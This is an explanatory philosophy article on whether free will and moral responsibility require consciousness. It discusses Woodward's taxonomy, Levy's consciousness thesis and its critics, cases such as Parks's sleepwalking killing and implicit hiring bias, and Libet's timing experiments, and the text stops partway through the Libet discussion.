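# Does free will require consciousness and self-awareness, and what capacity would make choice free?

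## What free will, consciousness and self-awareness mean

Free will is the kind of control over choices that makes them up to the one who chooses. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, mostly over whether anyone can have such control if earlier events fix everything that happens later. A separate question is what kind of being could have it. Many people, including philosophers and scientists, assume that only a conscious, self-aware being can choose freely, but few explain why.

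The assumption that free will requires consciousness gets much of its appeal from ordinary cases. Philip Woodward's *The Role of Consciousness in Free Action* opens with four. A dieter eats cake in the middle of the night and, when a spouse produces a video of it, points to a long history of sleepwalking. A driver sets out for the grocery store on a weekend, lets her mind drift, and finds that she has taken her weekday route to work. A basketball player on a fast break sets up to shoot, sees an open teammate out of the corner of her eye, and passes without thinking. A normally stingy television viewer resolves to give generously to a charity, then learns that the advertisers had flashed the word "GIVE" too briefly for her to see it consciously.

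Woodward thinks that neither the sleepwalker nor the driver seems to act from free will, and that their lack of awareness explains why. He finds intuition much less clear about the player and the donor. One reason may be that the four people are unaware of different things. The sleepwalker does not know that she is eating. The driver knows that she is driving but has lost track of where. The player sees the court but never stops to decide, while the donor knows what she is doing and is unaware only of one influence on her choice. Anyone who holds that freedom requires consciousness has to say which of these gaps in awareness matters, and the words "free" and "conscious" are too vague as they stand to settle that.

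### Free will and what people confuse it with

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common readings of what it means for a choice to be "up to" a person. The first is that she could have chosen otherwise, or at least refrained. The second is that she is the source of the choice. Many philosophers accept both but disagree about how much each requires.

A person is morally responsible for an action when it is fitting to praise or blame her for it. It seems unfair to blame people for what was never up to them, so most philosophers take free will to be necessary for responsibility, and some define free will as whatever control responsibility requires. Free will and responsibility still differ, because ignorance can excuse someone without reducing her control. A host who freely serves a dish, with no way of knowing that it is poisoned, controls what she does but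 deserves no blame. Much of the literature on consciousness is about responsibility, and Woodward, who draws on it, treats the overlap with free will as close enough for his purposes, though it may not always be.

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) calls resentment, gratitude, guilt and similar responses to the good or ill will people show "reactive attitudes". Having a hand stepped on by accident may hurt as much as having it stepped on in contempt, but the contempt normally causes a resentment that the accident does not.

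Freedom of action is the ability to do what one chooses. Hobbes, Hume and others held that a person could have done otherwise just in case, had she chosen otherwise, she would have done otherwise. The encyclopedia's counterexample is Luke, an agoraphobic whose fear leaves him unable even to choose to go outside. If he did choose to go out, he would go, because any situation in which he made that choice would be one in which the fear had loosened its hold. Luke therefore passes the test, though he has no control over the choice itself, and that control is what free will adds. (Woodward's phrase "free action" means an action that comes from free will, which is more than an action that nothing obstructs.)

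The feeling of freedom is a separate matter. In one experiment, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and a colleague had participants share a computer mouse with a confederate, who sometimes steered the cursor to a picture that the participants had just heard named. Participants rated those movements as more their own than similar ones without the prompt. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, their ratings never passed the midpoint of the scale when someone else had produced the movement. Woodward also points out that people may have been judging that they had acted without feeling that they had. The opposite mismatch is familiar from everyday life. Someone catches a glass as it falls from a table, before she has time to will anything, and still counts the catch as her own doing.

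### Why determinism is mostly a different dispute

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Libertarians (the term is unrelated to the political doctrine) hold that free will exists and requires that the past and the laws leave some choices open. Peter van Inwagen gives their best-known argument: if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws and from events before our birth, and since neither of those is up to us, our acts are not up to us either. Compatibilists reply that coercion, brainwashing and irresistible urges take away freedom, but causation alone does not.

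Neither side thereby commits itself on consciousness. Woodward lists four conditions that philosophers commonly place on a free action:

- Control: the agent generates the action, and no outside force compels it.
- Reasons-responsiveness: either she acts for a reason, or she would have acted on a different or better reason had she had one.
- Identification: the action expresses her "deep self", the values and commitments that make it truly her own.
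- Open future: earlier states of the agent and her surroundings, together with the laws, do not determine that she performs it.

Compatibilists and libertarians disagree about whether free will requires a future in which more than one choice is possible. If consciousness matters to free will, it matters mainly to control, reasons and identification, and both sides generally agree that a free agent decides in light of her reasons and values. A compatibilist and a libertarian can therefore agree that the absent-minded driver is unfree because she does not know where she is going, while still disagreeing about whether determinism rules out free will.

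The independence is not total. A few theorists, including Henry Stapp, have proposed that some quantities of a physical system have no definite values until the system stands in the right causal relation to a conscious state. If so, consciousness would help settle how an open future turns out. Woodward reports this as a minority view.

### Kinds of consciousness and self-awareness

Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and distinguished two kinds. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience. A state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. The throb of a toothache is phenomenal, while the sufferer's ability to report the pain, reason about it and ring a dentist depends on access consciousness.

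Felt experience and access usually occur together, and researchers mostly test for both by asking people what they noticed. A participant who reports nothing may therefore have lacked the experience or may only have lacked access to it. The driver presumably had some visual experience of the familiar streets, but she did not use that information to check her route against her plan to buy groceries. If her case is typical, free choice might require access, and it would take a separate argument to show that it also requires felt experience.

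A second distinction separates conscious creatures from conscious states. A creature is conscious when it is awake and responsive to its surroundings. A state, such as a perception or a thought, can fail to be conscious even while the creature is awake, and subliminal perception is the standard example. David Rosenthal and Josh Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, warn against inferring one from the other. They allow that lizards and frogs might be conscious creatures with no conscious states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) lists several further senses in which a creature may count as conscious, from bare sentience to awareness that one is aware. The donor was a conscious creature throughout, and her decision was conscious, but her perception of the flashed word was not. The claim that only a conscious being can choose freely is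 therefore much weaker than the claim that only a conscious intention can make a choice free, and evidence for the first gives little support to the second.

A being is self-aware when it represents itself as itself, or its mental states or actions as its own. In *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, Heather Browning and Walter Veit (2025) argue that experience can occur without any experience of a self, and that self-awareness comes in kinds and degrees. Bodily self-awareness is among the simpler kinds, and may only involve sensing the position and movement of one's body as distinct from its surroundings.

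In *Animal Self-Awareness*, the philosopher David DeGrazia describes a form of self-awareness that matters more for agency. When an infant touches her foot, she feels it in both her hand and her foot, but when she grabs a plastic block, she feels it only in her hand. She gradually learns which parts of the world belong to her body and that she can move them at will. A dog that runs through the house and out of the dog door to fetch a bone it left in the yard has a developed form of this awareness, because it locates itself on a mental map and recognises that it can act to get what it wants.

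Awareness of one's own thoughts and reasons is harder to demonstrate. DeGrazia cites work by David Smith and colleagues, who trained monkeys to answer visual puzzles with a joystick. A right answer earned food, a wrong answer brought a delay, and choosing a "pass" icon took the monkey straight to the next puzzle with neither. The monkeys often passed on difficult trials, as though they knew they were unsure. Later versions of the experiment make it harder to argue that they were merely torn between two answers and passed by default. In those versions, the food and delays came only after a whole series of trials, and monkeys that had learned to use the pass option on perceptual puzzles did so immediately on memory tests.

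Even so, knowing that one is unsure takes much less self-awareness than knowing why one is acting. The dog has a reason to run to the yard, but it could behave as it does without thinking of that reason as a reason. Philosophers who say that freedom needs self-awareness could mean the dog's kind, the monkey's kind or a richer kind.

### Four ways free action might depend on consciousness

Woodward sorts the possible connections into four views, and an example he takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele helps distinguish them. When drivers intend to turn, most signal out of habit and are not aware of doing it. They still signal for a reason, to warn other drivers, and the law can hold them responsible if they fail to.

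On the constitution view, a free action consists at least partly in a conscious episode, which its defenders identify as the experience of trying. A woman who does not know she is paralysed can try to raise her arm, and on this view she has done something even though no muscle moved. The driver has no experience of trying to signal, so her signalling is not free.

On the causal-dependence view, an action can be free without being conscious, provided that something conscious causes it. In the strong version, a conscious intention must cause the action. Woodward thinks signalling fails this test, because the driver consciously intends only to turn. One could object that her intention to turn triggers the habit. Whether that is enough depends on whether an intention must be about the action it causes. In the weak version, an action may also be free if it manifests a habit that the agent built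 up through conscious intentions. A learner thinks about the lever every time, and the experienced driver's habit of signalling developed from those deliberate acts, so her signalling can count as free.

A defender of the strong version can reject this solution and say that the purpose of a habit is to set a default, and that people do not freely choose their defaults. That reply seems to exclude too much, because it puts the basketball pass, and much of what skilled people do well, outside free will.

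Supporters of the counterfactual-dependence view judge whether an action is free by what the agent could do now, not by her history. They hold that an action is free only if she would have produced it consciously had the automatic mechanism fallen short. The driver's signalling meets this condition if she would have reached for the lever deliberately had the habit lapsed. It also matters that she could have consciously considered a reason not to signal. A tic or a heartbeat doesn't meet the condition, because nobody can consciously take it over. Woodward compares the conscious mind to a manager whose team is so good that she never has to step in, though she would if the project went wrong. This implies, oddly, that a person might act freely all her life even if her conscious states never caused any of her actions.

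The last option, the independence view, is that no necessary connection exists. Some cognitive scientists explain control as a feedback loop in which the brain compares a plan with its predicted outcome and with the outcome it perceives, and corrects the movement as it unfolds. If that is all control involves, the driver controls her signalling whether or not she is conscious of it, and she also has a reason for it. But the sleepwalker who gets the cake out of the refrigerator seems to have the same kind of control. A defender of independence must either accept that the sleepwalker acts freely or find something else she lacks, perhaps a connection between her action and the rest of her reasons and values.

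Woodward's own position combines two of the views. He thinks control probably requires that free actions trace back to conscious ones, as in the weak causal version, and that responsiveness to reasons requires the ability to bring one's reasons to consciousness. His survey draws on two arguments, one from the nature of the self and one from knowledge of one's own reasons. These arguments have stronger and weaker forms, which correspond to the first three views.

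### Necessary for any agent, or needed by creatures like us

Defenders of the constitution, causal and counterfactual views hold that no possible agent could act freely without the stated link to consciousness. A more modest claim is that humans, given the brains they have, need consciousness to do whatever free choice involves. Other kinds of agent might not need it, just as fish take in oxygen without lungs.

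Someone who accepts the independence view can also accept the modest claim. Psychologists have proposed many functions for consciousness in people, including planning sequences of actions and solving problems with several steps. Roy Baumeister argues that people can follow certain sequential thoughts, such as logical and causal ones, only consciously, and that they choose freely by rehearsing narratives built from such thoughts. Even if he is right, it might still be, in Woodward's phrase, "a fluke of our evolutionary history" that people need consciousness for this, and some other creature might do it without consciousness.

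The modest claim that people need consciousness to be free requires different evidence from the stronger claim that any free agent would need it. Experiments can show that human planning breaks down without awareness, which supports the modest claim but neither supports nor weakens the stronger one. A coherent example of a free agent without consciousness would refute the stronger claim, even if no such agent has ever existed, but it wouldn't show what people need. Findings that conscious intentions do less than people suppose could mean either that free action never required such intentions, or that it does require them and people are less free than they thought.

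## Whether a free agent must know what she is doing

The sleepwalker who eats the cake seems unfree because she has no idea that she is eating. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), the philosopher Neil Levy defends a "consciousness thesis" that would explain such cases. The thesis is that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. Levy himself believes that nobody is ever responsible for anything, because luck always undermines responsibility. According to Caruso's *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015), Levy defends the thesis anyway because he expects it to persuade more people than his argument from luck, and he thinks that fewer people would then receive blame they do not deserve.

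### What a responsible person must be conscious of

Levy holds that a person is blameworthy only if she is conscious of some of what makes her action bad, under a description that captures its badness. A host who unknowingly serves a poisoned dish does not meet this condition. Someone who stirs sugar into a rival's tea, believing it to be arsenic, does meet it, because the condition concerns the facts as she takes them to be. Levy does not require consciousness of every mental state behind an action, since nobody could meet that standard. He also does not require a conscious intention to set the action off, so he regards experiments on the timing of intentions as irrelevant to his thesis.

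On the usual view, the host's ignorance excuses her without reducing her control. But Levy argues that people don't control the moral significance of their actions when they are unaware of that significance. On his view, the host controls the serving but not the poisoning. If free will is control over one's choices, his thesis also applies to free will, though only for actions under certain descriptions.

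Levy calls information conscious when it is already shaping what a person thinks or does and she can recall it without effort, given any of a wide range of ordinary cues and without a leading question. This is close to Block's access consciousness. Block makes availability to many mental systems part of his definition, whereas Levy regards it as an empirical finding about conscious information.

Levy's thesis does not require felt experience, because the usual excuse is a lack of information. "I didn't see you there" excuses bumping into someone because the speaker did not know anyone was in the way, and how her visual experience felt makes no difference. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, reject Levy's thesis but agree with him on this point. Levy adds that philosophical zombies, imagined beings that function exactly as people do but feel nothing, would have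 all the awareness he requires. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, likewise treats access consciousness as plainly necessary for moral agency but argues that felt experience is not.

### The argument from the global workspace

Levy's argument relies on global workspace theory. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene and other neuroscientists later developed it into a theory of the brain. According to the theory, many specialised systems in the brain process information at once, mostly without the person's awareness. When attention strengthens a piece of information past a threshold, the brain broadcasts it to many other systems, including those for planning, decision-making, speech, long-term memory and emotion. Being broadcast in this way is what makes the information conscious.

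The argument then runs as follows:

1. A person is conscious of a fact, in the sense of access, only if her brain broadcasts information about it.
2. Only information that the brain broadcasts can interact with the full range of her beliefs, values, goals and commitments.
3. She is responsible for what makes her action good or bad only if, in that respect, the action expresses her values or is under her control.
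4. It expresses her values only if the morally significant facts have interacted with her attitudes as a whole, and it is under her control only if she can weigh those facts against her other reasons.
5. So she is responsible only if she is conscious of those facts.

The evidence for the second premise comes largely from skilled behaviour. Someone learning to drive a manual car has to think about each step of changing gear, but with practice each movement comes to trigger the next. Levy calls such a chain an "action script". Once triggered, it runs to the end and responds only to the kinds of information that practice has built into it. A script may therefore steer a car through familiar streets and still be insensitive to something that the driver would immediately recognise as a reason to stop if she were aware of it.

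Premises 3 and 4 draw on the two most popular accounts of responsibility. Some philosophers hold that people are responsible for actions that express who they are. According to Timmerman and Clancy (2015), in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, Levy thinks that who a person is consists in all her attitudes taken together. On his view, no single attitude expresses who she is until she has had the chance to check it against the rest. This is a large assumption. If a man has despised his brother for decades, one might think that the contempt is his own whether or not he has ever compared it with his other values.

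Other philosophers tie responsibility to control. Levy uses a standard from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who require that whatever produces the action respond to reasons, including moral reasons, in a regular and understandable pattern. A person does not meet this standard just because some reason would have stopped her. Levy chose it because it is undemanding, so anyone who fails it will also fail stricter ones.

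### A killing during apparent sleepwalking

On 24 May 1987 a Canadian man, Kenneth Parks, got up from the couch where he had fallen asleep, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home. He strangled his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed people. He seemed to notice the severe wounds to his own hands only then. He had been on good terms with both victims. He had a history of sleepwalking, as did many of his relatives. Two overnight recordings showed that his sleep was abnormal, and a jury acquitted him.

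Levy thinks his thesis explains why Parks was not to blame. Parks was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop. His brain therefore could not connect those facts with his affection for her or his other values, so the attack did not express his values. He also lacked control over the attack in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, because although some obstacle might have halted the script, it did not respond to moral reasons in any regular way.

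The verdict gives Levy less support than one might expect. In *R. v. Parks* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether sleepwalking counts as "non-insane automatism", which leads to an acquittal, or as a "disease of the mind", which leads to a special verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity. The court upheld the acquittal. In their paper *R. v. Parks*, Spitz and Grant (1993) write that the case depended on whether Parks's acts were involuntary and, if so, whether a disease of the mind had made them so. A judge can answer both questions without deciding whether a person who acts voluntarily must also be aware of what makes the act wrong.

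Levy attributes Parks's innocence to lack of awareness, whereas King and Carruthers attribute it to the shutdown of his capacities to evaluate and decide. Sleepwalking happens in the deepest stages of sleep, when parts of the brain that drive movement are active but most of the cortex is not, including the prefrontal areas involved in decisions. Most of the brain's networks for evaluating things are also inactive. If Parks was in that state, his values could not have influenced the attack, consciously or unconsciously. Sleepwalkers lack both awareness and these capacities, so we cannot tell from his case which lack excuses him.

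Scripts may also not explain everything that sleepers do. Levy discusses a woman who had taken zolpidem for insomnia. She got up in her sleep, logged in to her email and sent three messages in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day. Levy suggests that she was using skills she had practised so often that she no longer needed consciousness for them. That seems right for typing and pressing "send", but less obviously right for composing an invitation, which is more than a fixed series of movements.

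### Bias that people do not notice

A better test of the thesis is someone who is awake, with her values and judgment intact, and unaware only of one important fact. Levy finds such people in a 2005 hiring experiment by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen. Participants rated a man and a woman as candidates for police chief. One candidate was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was educated but not streetwise. Some participants read that the man was the streetwise one, and others that he was the educated one. Both groups rated the man as significantly better qualified. They justified this by considering street wisdom more important when he had it, and education more important when he had that.

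Levy assumes that these participants would have rejected a choice they recognised as sexist. The ratings do not prove this, since someone who was knowingly sexist might have used the same pretext. If the assumption is correct, the participants were conscious of a respectable criterion and compared it with their values, but they were not conscious of the preference that led them to it. Levy is willing to call the decision sexist, but he denies that its sexism expressed their values or was under their control, and he concludes that they were not directly to blame for it.

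Timmerman and Clancy object that an unconscious attitude may still express who someone is if he could have become conscious of it. A man who cared enough about equality would have examined how he chose, noticed the pattern and corrected it. If he never did, perhaps the bias is compatible with the rest of his values. Timmerman and Clancy suggest that advocates of control could similarly argue that a man controls a bias if he would have changed it had he cared more. This resembles the counterfactual view, on which an action is free if the agent could have consciously taken it over. The objection is less convincing where caring would not have helped, since someone can care a great deal about fairness, look hard for bias in himself, and find only plausible reasons for his choice.

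Levy also doubts that the relevant attitudes have any moral content. An unconscious association between men and careers may be only a belief about statistics, which does not reflect badly on the person who has it, even if it leads him to treat women unfairly. Timmerman and Clancy answer that other unconscious attitudes are worse. A man who constantly pursues his own interests and ignores everyone else's welfare may never have reflected on why, but the attitude behind his behaviour still seems to include a morally objectionable view of other people.

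The disagreement is partly about psychology. Some researchers think that implicit biases are simple associations between ideas. Carruthers thinks they are ordinary beliefs that people don't acknowledge, because their egalitarian convictions and wish to look good affect what they say. King and Carruthers support this by pointing out that people's stated attitudes move closer to their implicit ones when they have to answer quickly or while doing something else. Levy describes implicit attitudes as "patchy endorsements", which fall short of full beliefs. He says in his blog post *Implicit bias and moral responsibility* that his argument would still hold under most rival accounts, but not if implicit attitudes are structured beliefs. Carruthers's view is at least close to saying that they are, so Levy's verdict on bias depends on a psychological question that researchers have not settled.

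King and Carruthers think that blame may be appropriate even if biases are only associations between ideas, because an association doesn't produce a hiring decision by itself. An employer also draws on a great deal of other information, much of it conscious, and when he rejects a well-qualified candidate, he misjudges her. Levy could accept that the employer misjudges her and still deny that the employer is to blame for the sexism of the misjudgment, as opposed to its carelessness.

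### Responsibility without awareness

Several philosophers think that unawareness often fails to excuse people. Nomy Arpaly argues for this in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2002), using the example of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck has a chance to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, to men who are hunting for him. He shares his society's moral views and believes he ought to do it, but he finds he can't. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to what actually makes helping Jim right, although he isn't conscious of it as a reason and believes he is doing wrong. If praise required awareness of anything, it would surely be awareness of what makes the action right or of the fact that it is right, and on Arpaly's reading Huck has neither.

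Other philosophers, including James Montmarquet, deny that Huck deserves praise. Montmarquet argues that Huck lacks the belief that he should help Jim and so cannot act on it. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck's praiseworthiness against Montmarquet. Huck does know that Jim will lose his freedom if the men catch him. Perhaps he is then conscious of part of what makes helping Jim right, in which case Levy could praise Huck without giving up his thesis. But Levy requires consciousness under an appropriate description, and Huck does not think of Jim's freedom as a reason to disobey his conscience. How good a counterexample Huck is depends on what Levy counts as an appropriate description.

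In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), Angela Smith rejects the idea that people are responsible only for what they choose or voluntarily control. She holds that an attitude is a person's own, in the way responsibility requires, if it reflects her judgments about what is important or worthwhile. What people notice, forget and feel can reflect those judgments, just as their decisions can. In Smith's best-known case, a woman forgets to ring a friend on her birthday. She never decides to neglect her friend, and she is not conscious of any relevant fact. She would still normally feel guilty and apologise, and her friend could reasonably take the lapse as a sign of how much the friendship matters to her.

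George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) is about negligence and other failures to realise that one is acting wrongly or foolishly. Sher criticises the "searchlight view", his name for the claim that people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing. A dog owner who goes into a shop and forgets her dog in a hot car does not know that she is endangering it, but most people would blame her. On Sher's account, she is responsible if her failure to see that she is doing wrong comes from the same psychological make-up that normally enables her to respond to reasons.

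Suppose a woman promises to drive her neighbour to a hospital appointment, but when the time comes she is gardening and has forgotten. According to Levy's thesis, she is not directly to blame for leaving him stranded. A defender of the thesis can still trace her responsibility to an earlier moment. Perhaps she knew she might forget and consciously decided not to write the appointment down.

King and Carruthers accept that this strategy, known as "tracing", works for some cases but doubt that it works for all. The woman may have forgotten to write the appointment down, and then the defender has to explain why she is responsible for that. The explanation must eventually reach a point at which she was aware of the risk, and often there may be no such point. Even if there is, the earlier fault may be too small, since failing to make a note is usually much less serious than leaving a sick man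 without a way to get to hospital.

### Whether evaluation happens before awareness

While accepting global workspace theory, King and Carruthers also argue that forgetting can express a person's values directly. The brain cannot broadcast everything, so pieces of information compete for attention. Part of that competition depends on a network that compares unattended sights, sounds and memories with what the person values and wants. For example, someone absorbed in one conversation at a noisy party may suddenly hear her own name in another. Her brain must have processed the other conversation and treated her name as important before she was conscious of it.

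King and Carruthers apply this to an example of Levy's. A wife forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she chooses a necklace, guided by the knowledge that it is her anniversary, though she is not conscious of the date. Levy denies that she is responsible for forgetting, because she cannot easily bring the information to mind. King and Carruthers suggest that something, such as the date on the calendar, may have activated the memory, and that her brain ranked it below her plans for the evening. If she had cared more about the anniversary, she would probably have remembered it. The same could be true of the gardener's promise if seeing her neighbour's house activated the memory without making her aware of it.

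This challenges Levy more seriously than the intuitive examples do, because it targets his premise that only conscious information can interact with a person's values in the right way. It does not show that every lapse is blameworthy. King and Carruthers would be more lenient with a wife who had urgent problems at work than with one who was busy with her fantasy football league. They also admit that the theory has a disturbing consequence for parents who forget a child in a hot car. If the parent's brain registered the danger but kept attention on a meeting, the parent failed, in those circumstances, to have proper concern for the child. If no thought of the danger ever became active, the lapse reveals no lack of concern, but usually nobody can tell which happened.

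Levy could reply that a brief contest between one memory and one task is very different from an assessment in light of everything the woman cares about. King and Carruthers agree that conscious reflection draws on a wider range of beliefs and values, and that it often makes people more blameworthy, but they deny that it is necessary for responsibility. They and Levy disagree about how much of a person's outlook must influence an action before it counts as hers. If an action can be hers to a greater or lesser degree, consciousness may usually increase responsibility without being strictly required for it.

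### Levy's replies

In *Consciousness and Morality*, Shepherd and Levy (2020) argue that intuitions about forgetful friends and Huckleberry Finn are unreliable because they depend on ordinary beliefs about what consciousness does. They think the case for excusing someone who was unaware becomes much stronger once it is clear that people need consciousness to assess an action against their values and plans. They say that unawareness dramatically reduces both the person's control and how far the action expresses the person's will. But a reduction seems to support less blame rather than no blame, unless it takes the person below some minimum that responsibility requires.

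Levy gives a more specific explanation for intuitions about bias in an earlier post, *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*. He suspects that people imagine someone with a full-blown unconscious belief, such as that women make bad leaders, when the real attitude is weaker. He recommends settling on a theory of responsibility first and then applying it to bias more or less mechanically. But philosophers usually defend theories of responsibility partly by showing that they fit intuitions about cases, and Levy's thesis gains much of its appeal from the intuition that Parks was innocent. He would need a further argument to show why we should trust that intuition but not the one about the forgotten birthday.

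He also answers people who cite the complex behaviour of sleepwalkers as evidence that control does not need consciousness. People need consciousness to learn skills such as driving or playing the piano, even if they can later use them without it. Brain scans fit this, since learning a new skill activates large areas of the cortex, and the active areas shrink with practice. Someone might therefore be indirectly responsible for what she does automatically, because she consciously acquired the habit. This is similar to Woodward's suggestion that free actions trace back to conscious ones, and it has the same limits. For example, Parks consciously learned to drive, but that does not make him responsible for where he drove that night.

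### Whether beliefs and decisions are ever conscious

King and Carruthers raised a more radical problem in 2012, arguing that people may never be conscious of their own beliefs, judgments or decisions. Philosophers call these states "propositional attitudes" because each is an attitude towards something that could be true or false, such as believing that the shop is open. Levy (2011) summarises their point in *Consciousness, Implicit Attitudes and Moral Responsibility*. If no such state is ever conscious, then consciousness of attitudes cannot be what separates the actions for which people are responsible from the rest.

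The claim comes from Carruthers's theory of self-knowledge. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, argues that people learn about their own thoughts with the same mental faculty they use to work out what others are thinking. They have more evidence in their own case, because they can also interpret their feelings, mental images and inner speech. Suppose a man hears himself say inwardly, "I'll take the job." He is conscious of the words, but on Carruthers's theory they are not his decision. He interprets them as a sign that he has decided, much as he would interpret the same words from a friend as a sign that the friend had decided.

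Levy (2012), in *A Role for Consciousness After All*, replies that the evidence for this theory favours neither side in the dispute about responsibility. He argues that responsibility depends on whether people are conscious of the content of their attitudes, however they become conscious of it. The man knows that he is going to take the job, even if he knows it by interpretation, and he can consider whether it would be fair to his family. Peters (2014), in *Conscious Propositional Attitudes and Moral Responsibility*, finds this reply unsatisfactory. He would rather tie responsibility to consciously deciding to do something, which he distinguishes from having a decision that is itself a conscious state.

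Levy's reply fits the thesis of his later book well, because that thesis requires people to be conscious of facts about their actions. A man who stabs someone while awake is normally conscious that he is doing so, whatever the truth about conscious beliefs. The reply is less helpful when the morally significant fact is about the person's own attitudes, such as a preference for a candidate because the candidate is a man. If Carruthers is right, people can discover such a preference only by interpreting themselves, and the shifting standards in the police-chief experiment suggest that these interpretations easily go wrong.

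### How much responsibility would remain

Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, accepts Levy's thesis and argues that it excuses more people than Levy allows. The two agree about sleepwalkers and people with unconscious biases, but disagree about people who know the relevant features of their surroundings without knowing that those features are affecting them.

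Levy thinks that such people usually remain responsible. In one experiment, seminary students at Princeton walked across campus to give a talk and passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Among students told to hurry, 10 per cent stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those under no time pressure. The students may not have realised how strongly the hurry was influencing them. But according to Levy, they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help, and they could compare that with their values.

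Caruso offers cases that he thinks are harder for Levy. John Bargh and colleagues (1996) had people make sentences out of scrambled words and then report to an experimenter, who was busy talking to someone. Of those given words related to rudeness, 67 per cent interrupted, compared with 38 per cent of a control group and 16 per cent of those given words related to politeness. When interviewed, none of them suspected that the words had affected them. Caruso thinks it reasonable to suppose that the interrupters also did not see themselves as being rude and had made up some other reason for what they did. This goes beyond the evidence, because the interviews showed only that participants were unaware of the words' influence, and someone can be unaware of that while knowing that she is interrupting.

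His example of parole judges is stronger. A study of experienced judges in Israel found that they granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to 65 per cent after a food break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions had worn the judges out, so they defaulted to refusing parole. A tired judge knows that she is refusing parole, but she does not know that her refusal depends on her tiredness, which is what makes it unfair. She resembles the participants who unknowingly favoured a man. The hurried students were different, because they could see the man whose need for help made their behaviour wrong. So by his own principle, Levy should probably excuse the judges for the unfairness of their decisions.

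Caruso acknowledges that how often such excuses would apply is an empirical question. The evidence he used now looks weaker, because psychologists have since failed to reproduce many findings about priming and about willpower as a resource that runs out. King and Carruthers report that researchers disagree about what such effects amount to, how widespread they are, and how far they threaten responsibility. Caruso's argument changes little if hidden influences of the relevant sort are rare, but if they are common, people who want to keep ordinary practices of blame have a reason to reject Levy's thesis.

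### What recent research does to the workspace premise

Levy wrote in 2014 that almost all neuroscientists working on consciousness accepted global workspace theory. In 2020 he and Shepherd more cautiously acknowledged that his thesis depends on one of several theories of consciousness. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory, using brain recordings from 256 people who looked at pictures. Supporters of both theories had agreed beforehand on what each predicted. Workspace theorists expected a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly missing, and the prefrontal cortex carried less information about some features of the pictures than they had expected. One of the main predictions of integrated information theory also failed.

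These results count against a detailed account of how the brain produces conscious perception. Levy needs the less specific claim that people can relate a fact to their values as a whole only when they have access to that fact. He could give up the prediction about prefrontal bursts, and even the workspace model, if another account of access supported that claim.

Levy also does not need to settle how access relates to felt experience, which remains in dispute. Phillips (2026) rejects a proposal by Liad Mudrik and colleagues that every conscious state must be both accessible and capable of being felt. He objects that the proposal would end the controversies only if everyone agreed to adopt it. If some experiences turn out to be felt but inaccessible, workspace theory may be wrong about experience, but Levy's argument about access would be unaffected. A much more serious problem for his argument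 would be evidence that the brain can weigh information against a wide range of a person's values before she becomes aware of that information. Experiments in which people only look at pictures are not designed to test whether this happens.

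## Whether conscious intentions must cause free actions

Levy set aside experiments on the timing of intentions, but sceptics about free will often treat them as their best evidence. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People have free will only if their conscious intentions cause their actions.
2. Experiments show that conscious intentions do not cause actions.
3. So people do not have free will.

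The sceptic's argument does not depend on determinism. If unconscious brain processes produce every action and the conscious intention is only a by-product, the argument applies whether those processes are determined or partly random.

Whether conscious intentions must cause free actions depends on what counts as an intention. A proximal intention is an intention to act at once, and a distal intention is one to act later. Someone who decides on Monday to see a dentist on Friday has a distal intention. When she gets up on Friday to leave the house, she has a proximal one. Nearly all the experiments are about proximal intentions.

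### Libet's experiment

In the 1960s Kornhuber and Deecke placed electrodes on the scalps of people who were moving at times they chose. Averaging over many movements, they found a slow change in voltage, now called the readiness potential, that began one to two seconds before the movement. This early start was puzzling because people normally feel that they move almost as soon as they intend to.

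In 1983 the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues tried to time the intention itself. Participants watched a dot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. According to Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, they placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. He also reports that the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts preparing the action, or even decides on it, at least 350 milliseconds before the person is aware of wanting to act.

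Participants dated their intentions by reading a moving clock, an unusual method that Libet checked by having them time events he could measure independently, such as a touch on the skin. Lau (2009), in *Volition and the Function of Consciousness*, puts the error at about 50 milliseconds, which is too small to account for the gap. He also suspects that attending to an intention makes people date it too early, in which case the real gap would be larger.

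A more serious problem comes from a later experiment by Lau and colleagues, who applied a magnetic pulse to a brain area involved in preparing movements, either just after participants had moved or 200 milliseconds later. Participants then reported a longer interval between intending and moving. Lau infers that awareness of an intention may partly take shape after the action. But the pulse may have changed only what people reported, not when they had the intention. In that case the clock does not provide the reliable timing of intentions that Libet's argument depends on.

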